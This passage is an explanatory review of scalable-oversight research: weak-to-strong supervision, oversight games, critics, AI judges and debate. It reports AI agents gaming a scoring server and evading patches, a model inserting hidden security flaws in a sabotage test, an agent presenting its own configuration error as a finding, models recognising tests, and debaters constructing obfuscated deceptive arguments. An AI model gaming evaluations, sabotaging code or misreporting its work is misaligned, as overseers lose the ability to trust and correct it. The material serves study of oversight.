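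Later theory supports part of this account. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors and traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. The supervisor has to perform well on new examples and be well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy. Bowman and colleagues' participants were not well calibrated on MMLU. Training also has to stop before the student fits the weak labels too closely.

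### AI agents as the researchers

By 2026 researchers were using weak-to-strong supervision to test whether AI could do safety research itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The weak teacher was an open-weight model with half a billion weights, and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the kind of task on which plain training had done worst in 2023.

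Each agent had its own isolated workspace and could share findings and code with the others. The researchers removed the correct labels from these workspaces. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and a separate server returned a PGR score each time.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 hours of agent time, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and scored lower, though still almost three times the human result.

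One of the agents' methods estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, using the teacher's confidence and the strong model's own leaning. It corrects the labels, trains the strong model on them, then uses that model's predictions to correct the labels again. This method reached 0.78. A human researcher could have had this sort of idea, and the researchers say they could understand all of the agents' methods so far.

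Unlimited submissions let the agents optimize for the score, and they found ways to raise it that had nothing to do with supervision. One agent changed a single prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score went up. On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers hadn't foreseen any of these methods. They disqualified the entries they caught, but when they patched the set-up, the agents found new ways around it.

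Tests on other data are therefore better evidence than the 0.97 score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding, where the strong model's unaided judgement was much poorer.

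The gains did not carry over when Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's own training systems. The result improved by half a point, which is within the noise. The shorter account calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78, so how well the best method works on a production model is unknown. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw out the larger model's opinions well, because they asked it only for a one-token choice between two answers.

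A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to train models out of ten known faults, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The best methods significantly reduced each fault and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human-written ideas to start from didn't help. Anthropic presents the work as building on the earlier experiment, but the new work relies on benchmarks that already measure the faults.

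### Oversight as a game

None of these experiments gives the chance that oversight will fail for a given gap in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate it by treating oversight as a game. A Guard tries to keep control, and a usually stronger opponent, called Houdini, tries to get past it. The researchers, based at MIT, gave each AI model separate ratings for the two roles using the Elo system from chess, in which

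$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{Houdini}} - E_{\text{Guard}})/400}}$$

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and about a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat below some minimum general ability, then rises in a straight line and levels off once a model has mastered the game.

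The experiments used four games. In Mafia, villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge decides between two AI systems that argue for opposing answers. In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides harmful behaviour in a program and the Guard inspects it. In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and another model decides whether it succeeded. The table gives the estimated success rate when the overseen model scores 400 points higher than the first Guard in general ability.

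| Game | Oversight succeeds | What greater ability brings |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Detection improves faster than deception |
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters stay level |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Planting backdoors improves faster than finding them |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Guards improve, Houdinis stay roughly level |

Debate looks far better than the rest partly because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The Backdoor Code result is less alarming than it seems, because stronger models produced working backdoors more often but were no better at hiding them from the Guard.

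### Stacking overseers in a chain

These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, until the chain reaches the model of interest. Every step has to succeed. Shorter steps are easier, but there are more of them. If ability counts equally in both roles, *D* is the total gap in ability, *A* is the Guard's advantage over an equally able Houdini and *n* is the number of steps, then

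$$P(\text{chain succeeds}) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D/n - A)/400}}\right)^n$$

For a gap of 800 points, the formula gives these results:

| Steps | Guard's advantage of 600 points | No advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 65% | under 0.1% |
| 16 | 52% | under 0.1% |

When the game favours the Guard, a chain helps a lot, up to a point. Otherwise, extra steps only add chances to fail. A chain therefore doesn't remove the need to find a form of oversight that favours the overseer.

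Engels and colleagues calculated the odds for their chains from single games, without running a chain. They treated the steps as independent and assumed that a model becomes a reliable Guard once another has overseen it successfully. If one bad step corrupted the next overseer, the real odds would be worse. The Houdinis were also ordinary models instructed to play a part, so we may learn little from them about a model with aims of its own. The percentages are more useful for comparing games than as forecasts.

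### Can a chain of supervisors end in certainty?

Any chain of overseers raises the question of who oversees the last one. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that making the chain longer cannot resolve this. By November the paper was in its third version and had been retitled *Algorithmic unverifiability of safety for fixed and recursively self-improving systems*. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) cites it under the new title.

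The June version starts from Rice's theorem, proved in 1953. Take any property of what programs do, such as never giving a harmful answer, that some programs have and others lack. The theorem shows that no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it has the property. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A supervisor that examines only part of a system's behaviour can miss a violation in the rest.
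2. A supervisor able to represent everything a general AI system might do must be just as general.
3. If that supervisor can also rewrite itself, no procedure can always tell in advance whether it will still supervise correctly afterwards.
4. A further supervisor has the same problem, so the top of any finite tower lacks a guarantee.

This rules out a universal procedure but not proofs about particular systems. People prove individual programs correct, and according to the paper, exhaustive search could in principle settle the safety of one fixed, finite system, though this may take a prohibitive amount of computation. The third step also assumes that supervisors modify themselves, so it doesn't apply if a developer freezes a supervisor's weights.

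The more practical reply is that oversight may not need certainty. Engineers don't prove that an aircraft will never crash. They try to show that crashes are rare enough. Suppose a system passes *n* tests drawn at random from the situations it will meet in use. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of that would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so 3,000 tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand uses.

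Gumbau Mezquita anticipates this reply and constructs a system that behaves well on every test and badly on everything else, and that changes as tests are added so that it always passes. But the construction depends on knowing the test set in advance. Tests drawn at random from real use would expose such a system almost at once. The objection applies again if the system can recognise a test, and the *International AI Safety Report* warned that models increasingly can. The dispute then depends on whether the tests resemble real use, which undecidability doesn't settle. Gumbau Mezquita also says that whether a particular system ever fails in this way is an empirical question.

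Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure with the same statistical confidence takes about three million tests. Engels and colleagues also point out that if a failure would be permanent, the chance of still being in control shrinks with every round. At a 1% risk per round, it falls to half after 69 rounds. Their estimated success rates are far below 99%, so the weakness of present overseers is a more immediate obstacle than the lack of a proof.

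### Adjusting caution to the record of failures

Calibrated conservatism, the method of Overman and Bayati, gives a statistical guarantee without assuming that the future resembles the past. A strong agent proposes several actions and rates each for usefulness. One of the options must be a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers score every option, and the method adds up how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for the fallback. It then picks the action with the highest value of

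$$\text{usefulness} - \lambda \times \text{difference from the fallback}$$

The number λ sets the level of caution. It rises after each harmful action and falls slightly after each safe one. If the developer will tolerate harm in 5% of cases, each rise is 19 times as large as each fall, so 19 safe actions cancel one harmful action. If harm is more frequent than that, caution keeps growing. Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of harm exceeds the target by at most an amount inversely proportional to the number of actions, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

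They tested it on 300 real software problems. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each problem, with a different amount of effort for each. Half the time, it had instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the solutions, each seeing four randomly chosen files from the project. The low-effort solution served as the fallback.

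| Rule for choosing a solution | Sabotaged solutions chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept sabotage close to or below the target, but it greatly reduced the number of problems solved. It is also doubtful that the overseers contributed much. Most of the safety came from using the fallback more often, and little came from spotting the flaws. On these figures, a developer who ignored the overseers, took the thorough solution for a random 9% of problems and used the fallback for the rest would expect 5% sabotage and 13.5% of problems solved. The overseers improved on that by about two problems in 300.

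In a second test, on text adventure games that label unethical actions, the loss in performance was smaller. With a target of 15%, the agent's violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7% in one game, with no loss of reward.

Overman and Bayati say their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes because it controls an average and learns from failures. It also needs someone to find out afterwards whether each action did harm. The researchers knew this in the software test because they had arranged the sabotage themselves. Where nobody can check the work, that information would have to come from another fallible judge, and any harm the judge missed would lower the level of caution.

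## Dividing hard judgements and using AI critics

A supervisor who can't judge a piece of work as a whole may still be able to judge parts of it, or to confirm a fault someone else has pointed out. Researchers have tried to use both abilities by splitting hard questions into easier ones, most of which AI models can answer, and by training models to criticise work so that a person only has to check the criticism.

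### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification for tasks that no person can do or judge alone, such as setting economic policy. A person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, several copies of the model being trained answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself. This makes it a better assistant, so the person and the copies can take on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

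In their version, four processes run at the same time:

1. A person takes a question, asks the model a fixed number of subquestions one after another, and writes a final answer. The system records every choice.
2. A second model learns from these records to imitate the person, both in choosing subquestions and in combining the answers.
3. The second model takes the person's place and works through many more questions with the first model.
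4. The first model learns to give the resulting answers directly, without any subquestions.

At first the model answers at random, so the person gets right only the questions they could have answered unaided. The model learns those easy answers, the person uses them to answer slightly harder questions, and so on. If all goes well, the model ends up approximating a huge team of people. If each question were divided into five subquestions, four levels of division would produce 5⁴ = 625 questions at the bottom. Nobody has to assemble such a team, because in each round the model has already learned to do the work of the levels below.

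These tasks have no answer key. What counts as a good answer depends on what the person asks and how they weigh the replies. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant with an extra safeguard, in which the person also inspects the model, with its help, whenever the training target changes.

Christiano and colleagues suggest using the method on a hundred-page design document, with the question of what the largest risks are. Suppose the document describes a hospital's emergency power supply. The questions might divide like this:

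- What are the largest risks in this design?
  - Can the generators carry the emergency load?
    - What is their total output?
    - How much power does the equipment on the emergency circuit draw?
  - How long would the fuel last?
  - How quickly does the supply switch over?

A copy of the model can answer each of the lowest-level questions by reading a page or two. If the output is 2,000 kilowatts and the load is 1,700, the person learns that the margin is 15%. They still have to decide whether that is enough and whether it matters more than a small fuel tank, but they don't have to read the document.

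Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computing problems. In one, the model was given a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and had to say where an item would be after many shuffles. This question is easy to divide, because you can find an item's place after 40 shuffles by asking where it is after 20, then where an item in that place would be after 20 more. The model learned all five problems almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. However, the person's role was filled by a hand-written program that could already divide every question. The tests show that the training cycle can work without an answer key, but not that people can divide real work this way.

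### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by DeepMind researchers, proposed dividing the work of judging. The user first trains a simple agent with a reward model based on their own unaided feedback. That agent then helps the user judge the work of a second, more capable agent. The user trains a new reward model on these assisted judgements and uses it to train the second agent, which can then help the user judge a third.

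Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. The user would have to read the whole novel to score it properly. Instead, an assistant summarises the plot, checks the spelling, follows how the characters develop and assesses the prose. Most educated people could do each of these jobs, so the user can judge whether the assistant does them well. Human judgement therefore enters at every level, but with each level the user does a smaller share of the work and has to trust the assistants more.

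Leike and colleagues regard their method as a form of iterated amplification. In the 2018 experiments the model learned by copying the team's answers, while here it learns from a reward for anything the assisted user approves of. It can produce work that nobody on the team could have written, but it can also exploit whatever the team fails to check. *AI Alignment* adds that accurate feedback isn't enough and that people also need tools that reveal deceptive behaviour in the agent and the reward model.

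Mistakes may also build up from level to level, which Leike and colleagues leave as an open question. Suppose an answer is right only if all five of its subanswers are right, and the model gets 99% of the lowest questions right. The chance of a right answer after *d* levels is

$$0.99^{5^d}$$

which is 95% after one level, 78% after two and 28% after three. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this, with accuracy slipping a little at each extra level.

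Leike and colleagues suggest using groups of agents to reduce mistakes. If three copies vote on every question and their mistakes are independent, a 1% error rate falls to 0.03%. The chance that at least one of five such answers is wrong is then 0.15%, still below the original 1%, so errors shrink from one level to the next. But copies of one model often make the same mistake, which voting can't correct.

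### When the fault lies between the parts

Both methods assume that a hard task can be divided into parts that someone can check, without losing anything important. Christiano and colleagues need only a weak version of this assumption, in which a person with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Leike and colleagues need a stronger version. They say the parts must cover every aspect of the task, because an agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses.

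Suppose the hospital's generators need cooling water, and the water pumps are on a circuit that loses power in an outage. The electrical chapter correctly shows that the emergency load is within the generators' capacity, and the cooling chapter correctly shows that the pumps deliver enough water. Every question in the list above gets a true and reassuring answer, but the generators overheat in the first long power cut. To find the fault, someone has to ask what each system needs from the others while the mains are off. A design with 40 systems has 780 pairs to ask about, which is manageable for a model, but it also has 9,880 groups of three.

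AI models already make mistakes of this kind. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave models some of its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who checked only the number of failed runs would have found it correct. Comparing the conclusion with the settings reveals the mistake.

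Adding up marks for the parts can also mislead. The best models in Epoch's test met 65% of the points on its marking scheme, but Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task.

Some questions don't become easier when divided. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example of how to solve climate change. That question leads to difficult economic questions, which depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

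Defenders of the approach have several replies. Christiano and colleagues say that the division doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them. The copies can also work in turn, so a person who learns that the generators use water cooling can then ask about the pumps. Companies divide difficult work among people with rival interests, which copies of a model trained only to solve the problem would not have. The trained model also learns to answer the whole question at once, without dividing it, and may learn ways of understanding it as a whole. Leike and colleagues would have one agent propose how to divide the judging and another point out what the proposal leaves out.

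The replies make it plausible that such a team would do better on average, but a supervisor also needs to know which faults the team will keep missing. If nobody asks about the pumps, the team will call the design safe, and a model that noticed the problem would then be trained not to mention it. Asking questions one after another helps only if the person sees that a question is worth asking. An agent that looks for omissions seems more promising, since it could read the whole document, but neither paper tested this on real work.

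### Training a critic

Leike and colleagues use a formula from logic to describe the simplest case with an assistant:

$$\exists x\, \forall y : \varphi(x, y)$$

It can be read as "there is a design *x* that survives every objection *y*". One agent proposes the design, another looks for an objection that defeats it, and the user only has to judge whether that objection holds. A critic that has read the whole hospital design might write that the pumps lose power in an outage, and an engineer could confirm this by reading two pages.

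Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI built an early critic of this sort. They collected more than 6,000 questions about short texts and a written summary answering each one. They also had people write critiques of summaries, then fine-tuned a language model to write both summaries and critiques. Because the same model did both, they expected it to be able to detect as a critic any mistake it could detect as a writer.

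They then asked reviewers to find faults in summaries. A model had written some and people had written others, including a set with a deliberately hidden flaw. For half the work, the reviewers also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which reviewers found a fault | 54% | 78% |
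| Average rating of the model's summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Reviewers' criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary with a hidden flaw | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The last three rows cover the summaries with hidden flaws, whose writers decided which criticisms were valid. The critic helped a lot, but reviewers who used it still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. Most of the additional faults they found were minor.

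The share of invalid criticisms hardly changed, but the figures imply that their number rose from about 0.2 per summary without the critic to about 0.4 with it. All of these summaries had a real flaw, so the test doesn't show how often a critic would persuade people to reject sound work. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look the same as a good critique of a poor one.

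Invented faults do more harm as models improve. Suppose a critic persuades reviewers to reject 80% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones. If half of 1,000 answers are flawed, reviewers reject 400 of them and 50 sound ones, so 11% of the rejections are mistakes. If only 50 are flawed, reviewers reject 40 of them and 95 sound ones. Mistakes then make up 70% of the rejections, so a developer who trained on these verdicts would mostly be penalising sound answers.

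OpenAI later applied the idea to code. In *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues used critic models to point out mistakes that the model writing the code or the people reviewing it might miss.

### Faults a model detects but doesn't state

A model may be able to detect a poor answer without giving a reason that a person would accept. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model answer the same question twice and comparing two ways of choosing the better answer. In one, the model scored how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and a person judged how serious the criticism was.

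Selecting summaries by the model's own scores gave better results than selecting them by its critiques. Larger models wrote more useful critiques, but the gap between the two methods stayed about the same. A set of logic puzzles showed a similar gap, but critiques worked better than scores on addition and reading comprehension.

The gap matters because a supervisor can check a stated fault but has to take a bare score on trust. It doesn't prove that the model was withholding specific faults, though. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might have recognised the style of a reviewer who tended to write weaker summaries. They trained the critic only to imitate people's critiques, and a critic rewarded for convincing people might learn to write persuasive but false criticisms.

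### Weak critics for stronger models

In these experiments the critic was as capable as the writer. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tried much weaker critics in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. The strong model answers a question, the weak model comments, and the strong model revises its answer. They argue that a critic doesn't need to know the right answer to point out that a step is missing or that a special case needs checking.

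They used three tests: GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions; IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions; and 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the first two, a model with 3.8 billion weights criticised one with 14 billion. On AIME, the critic had 1.7 billion weights and the model it criticised had 8 billion.

| Test | Right on one attempt, alone | With the critic | Right at least once in 16, alone | With the critic |
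|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| AIME | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

On AIME, the critic solved only 40% of the problems itself at the first attempt, yet the stronger model did better with its comments, though by only two problems out of 60. A higher score over 16 attempts can just mean that the answers were more varied. GPQA has four options per question, so someone who guessed at random 16 times would get the right answer at least once on 99% of the questions.

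It is also unclear how much the critic's comments contributed, because Jin and colleagues didn't test how well the strong model revises its answer without a critique. Saunders and colleagues made that comparison in 2022 and found revision without a critique hard to improve on. A test by Jin and colleagues suggests the same. Where they could, they reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the strong model still scored 88.0% on IFEval over 16 attempts, keeping about ten of the 13 points gained.

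Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to work without the critic. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. The model learned to predict the same words without the critique as it would after reading it. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On a different set of GPQA questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% partway through training, then fell to 39.3% by the end.

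The filter is the main obstacle to using this for oversight, because someone has to know whether the revised answer is correct. The method in this form therefore doesn't work on the tasks where it would be most useful. The study does suggest that weak supervisors can give useful comments on work they couldn't have done themselves.

### AI judges prefer their own work

When developers let an AI model decide which of two answers is better, or whether a critique is sound, the model may favour its own work. *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* reports a test in which models such as GPT-4 scored news summaries from one to five. If a model gives its own summary a 3 and another model's summary a 2, the other summary's share of the total is

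$$\frac{2}{2 + 3} = 0.4$$

A share below 0.5 means the model preferred its own work. But its summary may have been better, so a low share doesn't prove bias.

If a developer uses the same model, or a closely related one, to write answers and to judge them, any real bias of this kind will affect the scores, and more comparisons won't remove it. Training will then strengthen the model's habits, including bad ones, and may discard better examples written by people. Hiding the author's name may not be enough, since a model may recognise its own writing. GPT-4 was much better at recognising its own writing than the two weaker models in the test.

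A developer can measure the bias by giving the judge pairs in which experts found the human answer better, and counting how often it picks the other one. Using another company's judge may also help, although models trained on similar text could have the same bias.

Critics do less harm than judges in this respect, because a person can check a fault that a critic points out. But a critic that is biased towards the work may point out no faults, leaving the person nothing to check. The risk is greater when the same model writes and criticises the work, as in the 2022 experiment. Debate is meant to keep faults from going unmentioned by having a second AI system defend the opposing answer.

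## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

A critic trained to imitate people has little reason to search hard for faults. In debate, a second AI system is rewarded for winning the argument, so it gains from exposing any fault the judge will recognise. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people can't judge directly.

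### The protocol

The game has two AI debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, and a human judge:

1. Both debaters receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and reinforcement learning adjusts both debaters to win more often.

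The debaters can be two copies of one model. Once trained, the model can answer questions without a debate. A reward model can replace the human judge in most debates.

One of the paper's examples is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument, so the judge never hears everything there is to say about either place. A debater that abandons its line, for instance by switching to Hawaii, should lose.

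The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater does best by telling the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

### How a limited judge can settle a hard question

Suppose Alice says that the 1,024 entries in a ledger add up to 51,210, and Bob disputes it. The judge has time for a few sums and can look up only one entry. In each round, Alice gives a total for each half of the disputed entries, and the judge checks that the two add up to the total Alice is defending. If that total is wrong, at least one of the two new totals must be wrong too, and Bob picks a half with a wrong total for the next round.

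| Round | Entries still in dispute | Alice's total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 1,024 | 51,210 | 51,200 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | 25,510 | 25,500 |
| 2 | 513 to 768 | 12,810 | 12,800 |
| 5 | 737 to 768 | 1,640 | 1,630 |
| 9 | 743 and 744 | 115 | 105 |
| 10 | 743 | 60 | 50 |

After ten rounds the judge looks up entry 743, finds 50, and Bob wins. If all of Alice's totals had been right, Bob would have had no wrong half to pick, and the last entry would have matched Alice's figure. Doubling the ledger adds only one round, so a million entries would take 20. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the primes below a very large number, and at the end the judge only has to test whether one number is prime.

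Their general result uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They model the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI system supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also settle problems in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check. With a debate between perfect players, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

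The result extends the formula for a design that survives every objection. If *H* is the judge, *q* the question and each *x* a statement, Alice can win when

$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3 \cdots : H(q, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots) = 1$$

Alice can make an opening statement that leaves her an answer to any reply Bob gives, and to any reply after that, until the judge accepts. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move. Irving and colleagues therefore offer it as an analogy rather than a forecast.

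"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the few pixels the debaters chose to reveal. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, which made the judge's job easier than it would be with arguments in words.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

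In the ledger example, Bob always knows which half is wrong. Suppose instead that one entry in Alice's copy of the ledger is wrong and neither debater knows which, though both can tell from the bank balance that the total is too high. Bob now has to guess in every round, and the chance of reaching the wrong entry is

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}024}$$

Otherwise the judge finds a correct entry, just as if Alice's total had been right and Bob had been bluffing.

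Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a debater makes a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. The problem turned up when they tested debate with people as debaters and judges. They had already found ways to stop several other tricks. For example, to stop debaters from changing what they claimed to have meant, they introduced cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of its opponent that doesn't know what was said later in the debate. But they had no fix for obfuscated arguments.

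Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater argues that the number has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above it, so it has none. The honest debater can prove that the number has factors, but can't say which of the two claims is false without finding a factor. They think a judge would see through this argument, because factoring is known to be hard. They were more worried about physics questions. For every one they studied, they could build obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones.

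A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where the error will be. It picks a plausible subclaim that would support its answer and that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. It argues for that subclaim in the same way, and repeats this many times. Eventually it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors or sturdy enough to survive a few, and that neither kind of argument can justify many important decisions.

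### Writing the whole argument out

One reply is to make Alice write out every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which Bob reads the full argument and points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can win without doing much more work than the problem requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Under suitable conditions, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

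Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because its methods have a clear flaw, and estimates that 75% of people would agree. If Bob disputes this step, human raters look at that study alone. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

Since people disagree, the guarantee depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to their judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number *K*. If the chance of a "yes" on each judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance of a "yes" on the whole question shifts by less than *K* points. The number of human judgements the protocol needs grows with *K*², not with the length of the argument. When a conclusion needs a "yes" on all of 1,000 separate judgements, *K* can be about 1,000, and the protocol doesn't reduce the number of human judgements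 needed.

The protocol also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that those judgements aren't systematically wrong. Its most demanding assumption is that there is an argument that people could check in full and that is short enough to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may fail because an AI system's own reasoning may be short while the version people can follow is too long to produce. Breaking the reasoning into subproblems avoids writing it all out, but brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

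### Asking for probabilities

The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the subproblems but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides the question into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

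In the ledger with one unknown error, Bob could give each half a 50% chance of being right. If Alice doesn't know where the error is, it can only guess which figure to challenge, so on average it gains nothing. If the total is right and Alice knows that both halves are right, it can challenge either figure as too low and win. Bob no longer loses for not finding an error that Alice can't find either.

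The price is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion needs 1,000 true subclaims, and Bob gives each a 99.9% chance. Each estimate is almost right, so Alice has little to challenge. But if the subclaims were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

The protocol therefore works only for questions where Alice can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion stays the same when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. For example, a programmer might provide many overlapping tests so that the case for the code's correctness doesn't depend on any single test. If every available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects the answer even when it is right. An honest Bob can still win on average against false answers, with effort comparable to Alice's.

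A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. Practical evidence is scarce. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used the protocol to train AI debaters on long-context reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They took care to match the rewards to the theory, but present the result as a case of misaligned incentives.

### What the experiments up to 2024 found

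Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. In many experiments, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy resembles ordinary training on human feedback because the judge hears only one side.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe a mixed record for debate. In 2022, short debates between people failed to help judges answer questions about the QuALITY stories. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, got better results with longer debates about a text that only the debaters could see. Debate beat consultancy when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language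 models helped weaker judges who couldn't see the text, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic tasks, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone, and its advantage over consultancy was smaller than when the text was hidden from the judge.

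Comparing debate with consultancy can also make debate look better than it is. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael pointed out that the AI judge in one earlier experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a follow-up, used a better-calibrated judge and trained the debaters. Earlier attempts to train debaters had produced no significant gain. In the follow-up, the judge still became more accurate as the debaters got stronger, but not as the consultants did.

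### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. One model proposed a solution and a critic could agree or disagree, so neither had to defend an assigned answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and scored the judges giving equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy |
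|---|---|---|---|
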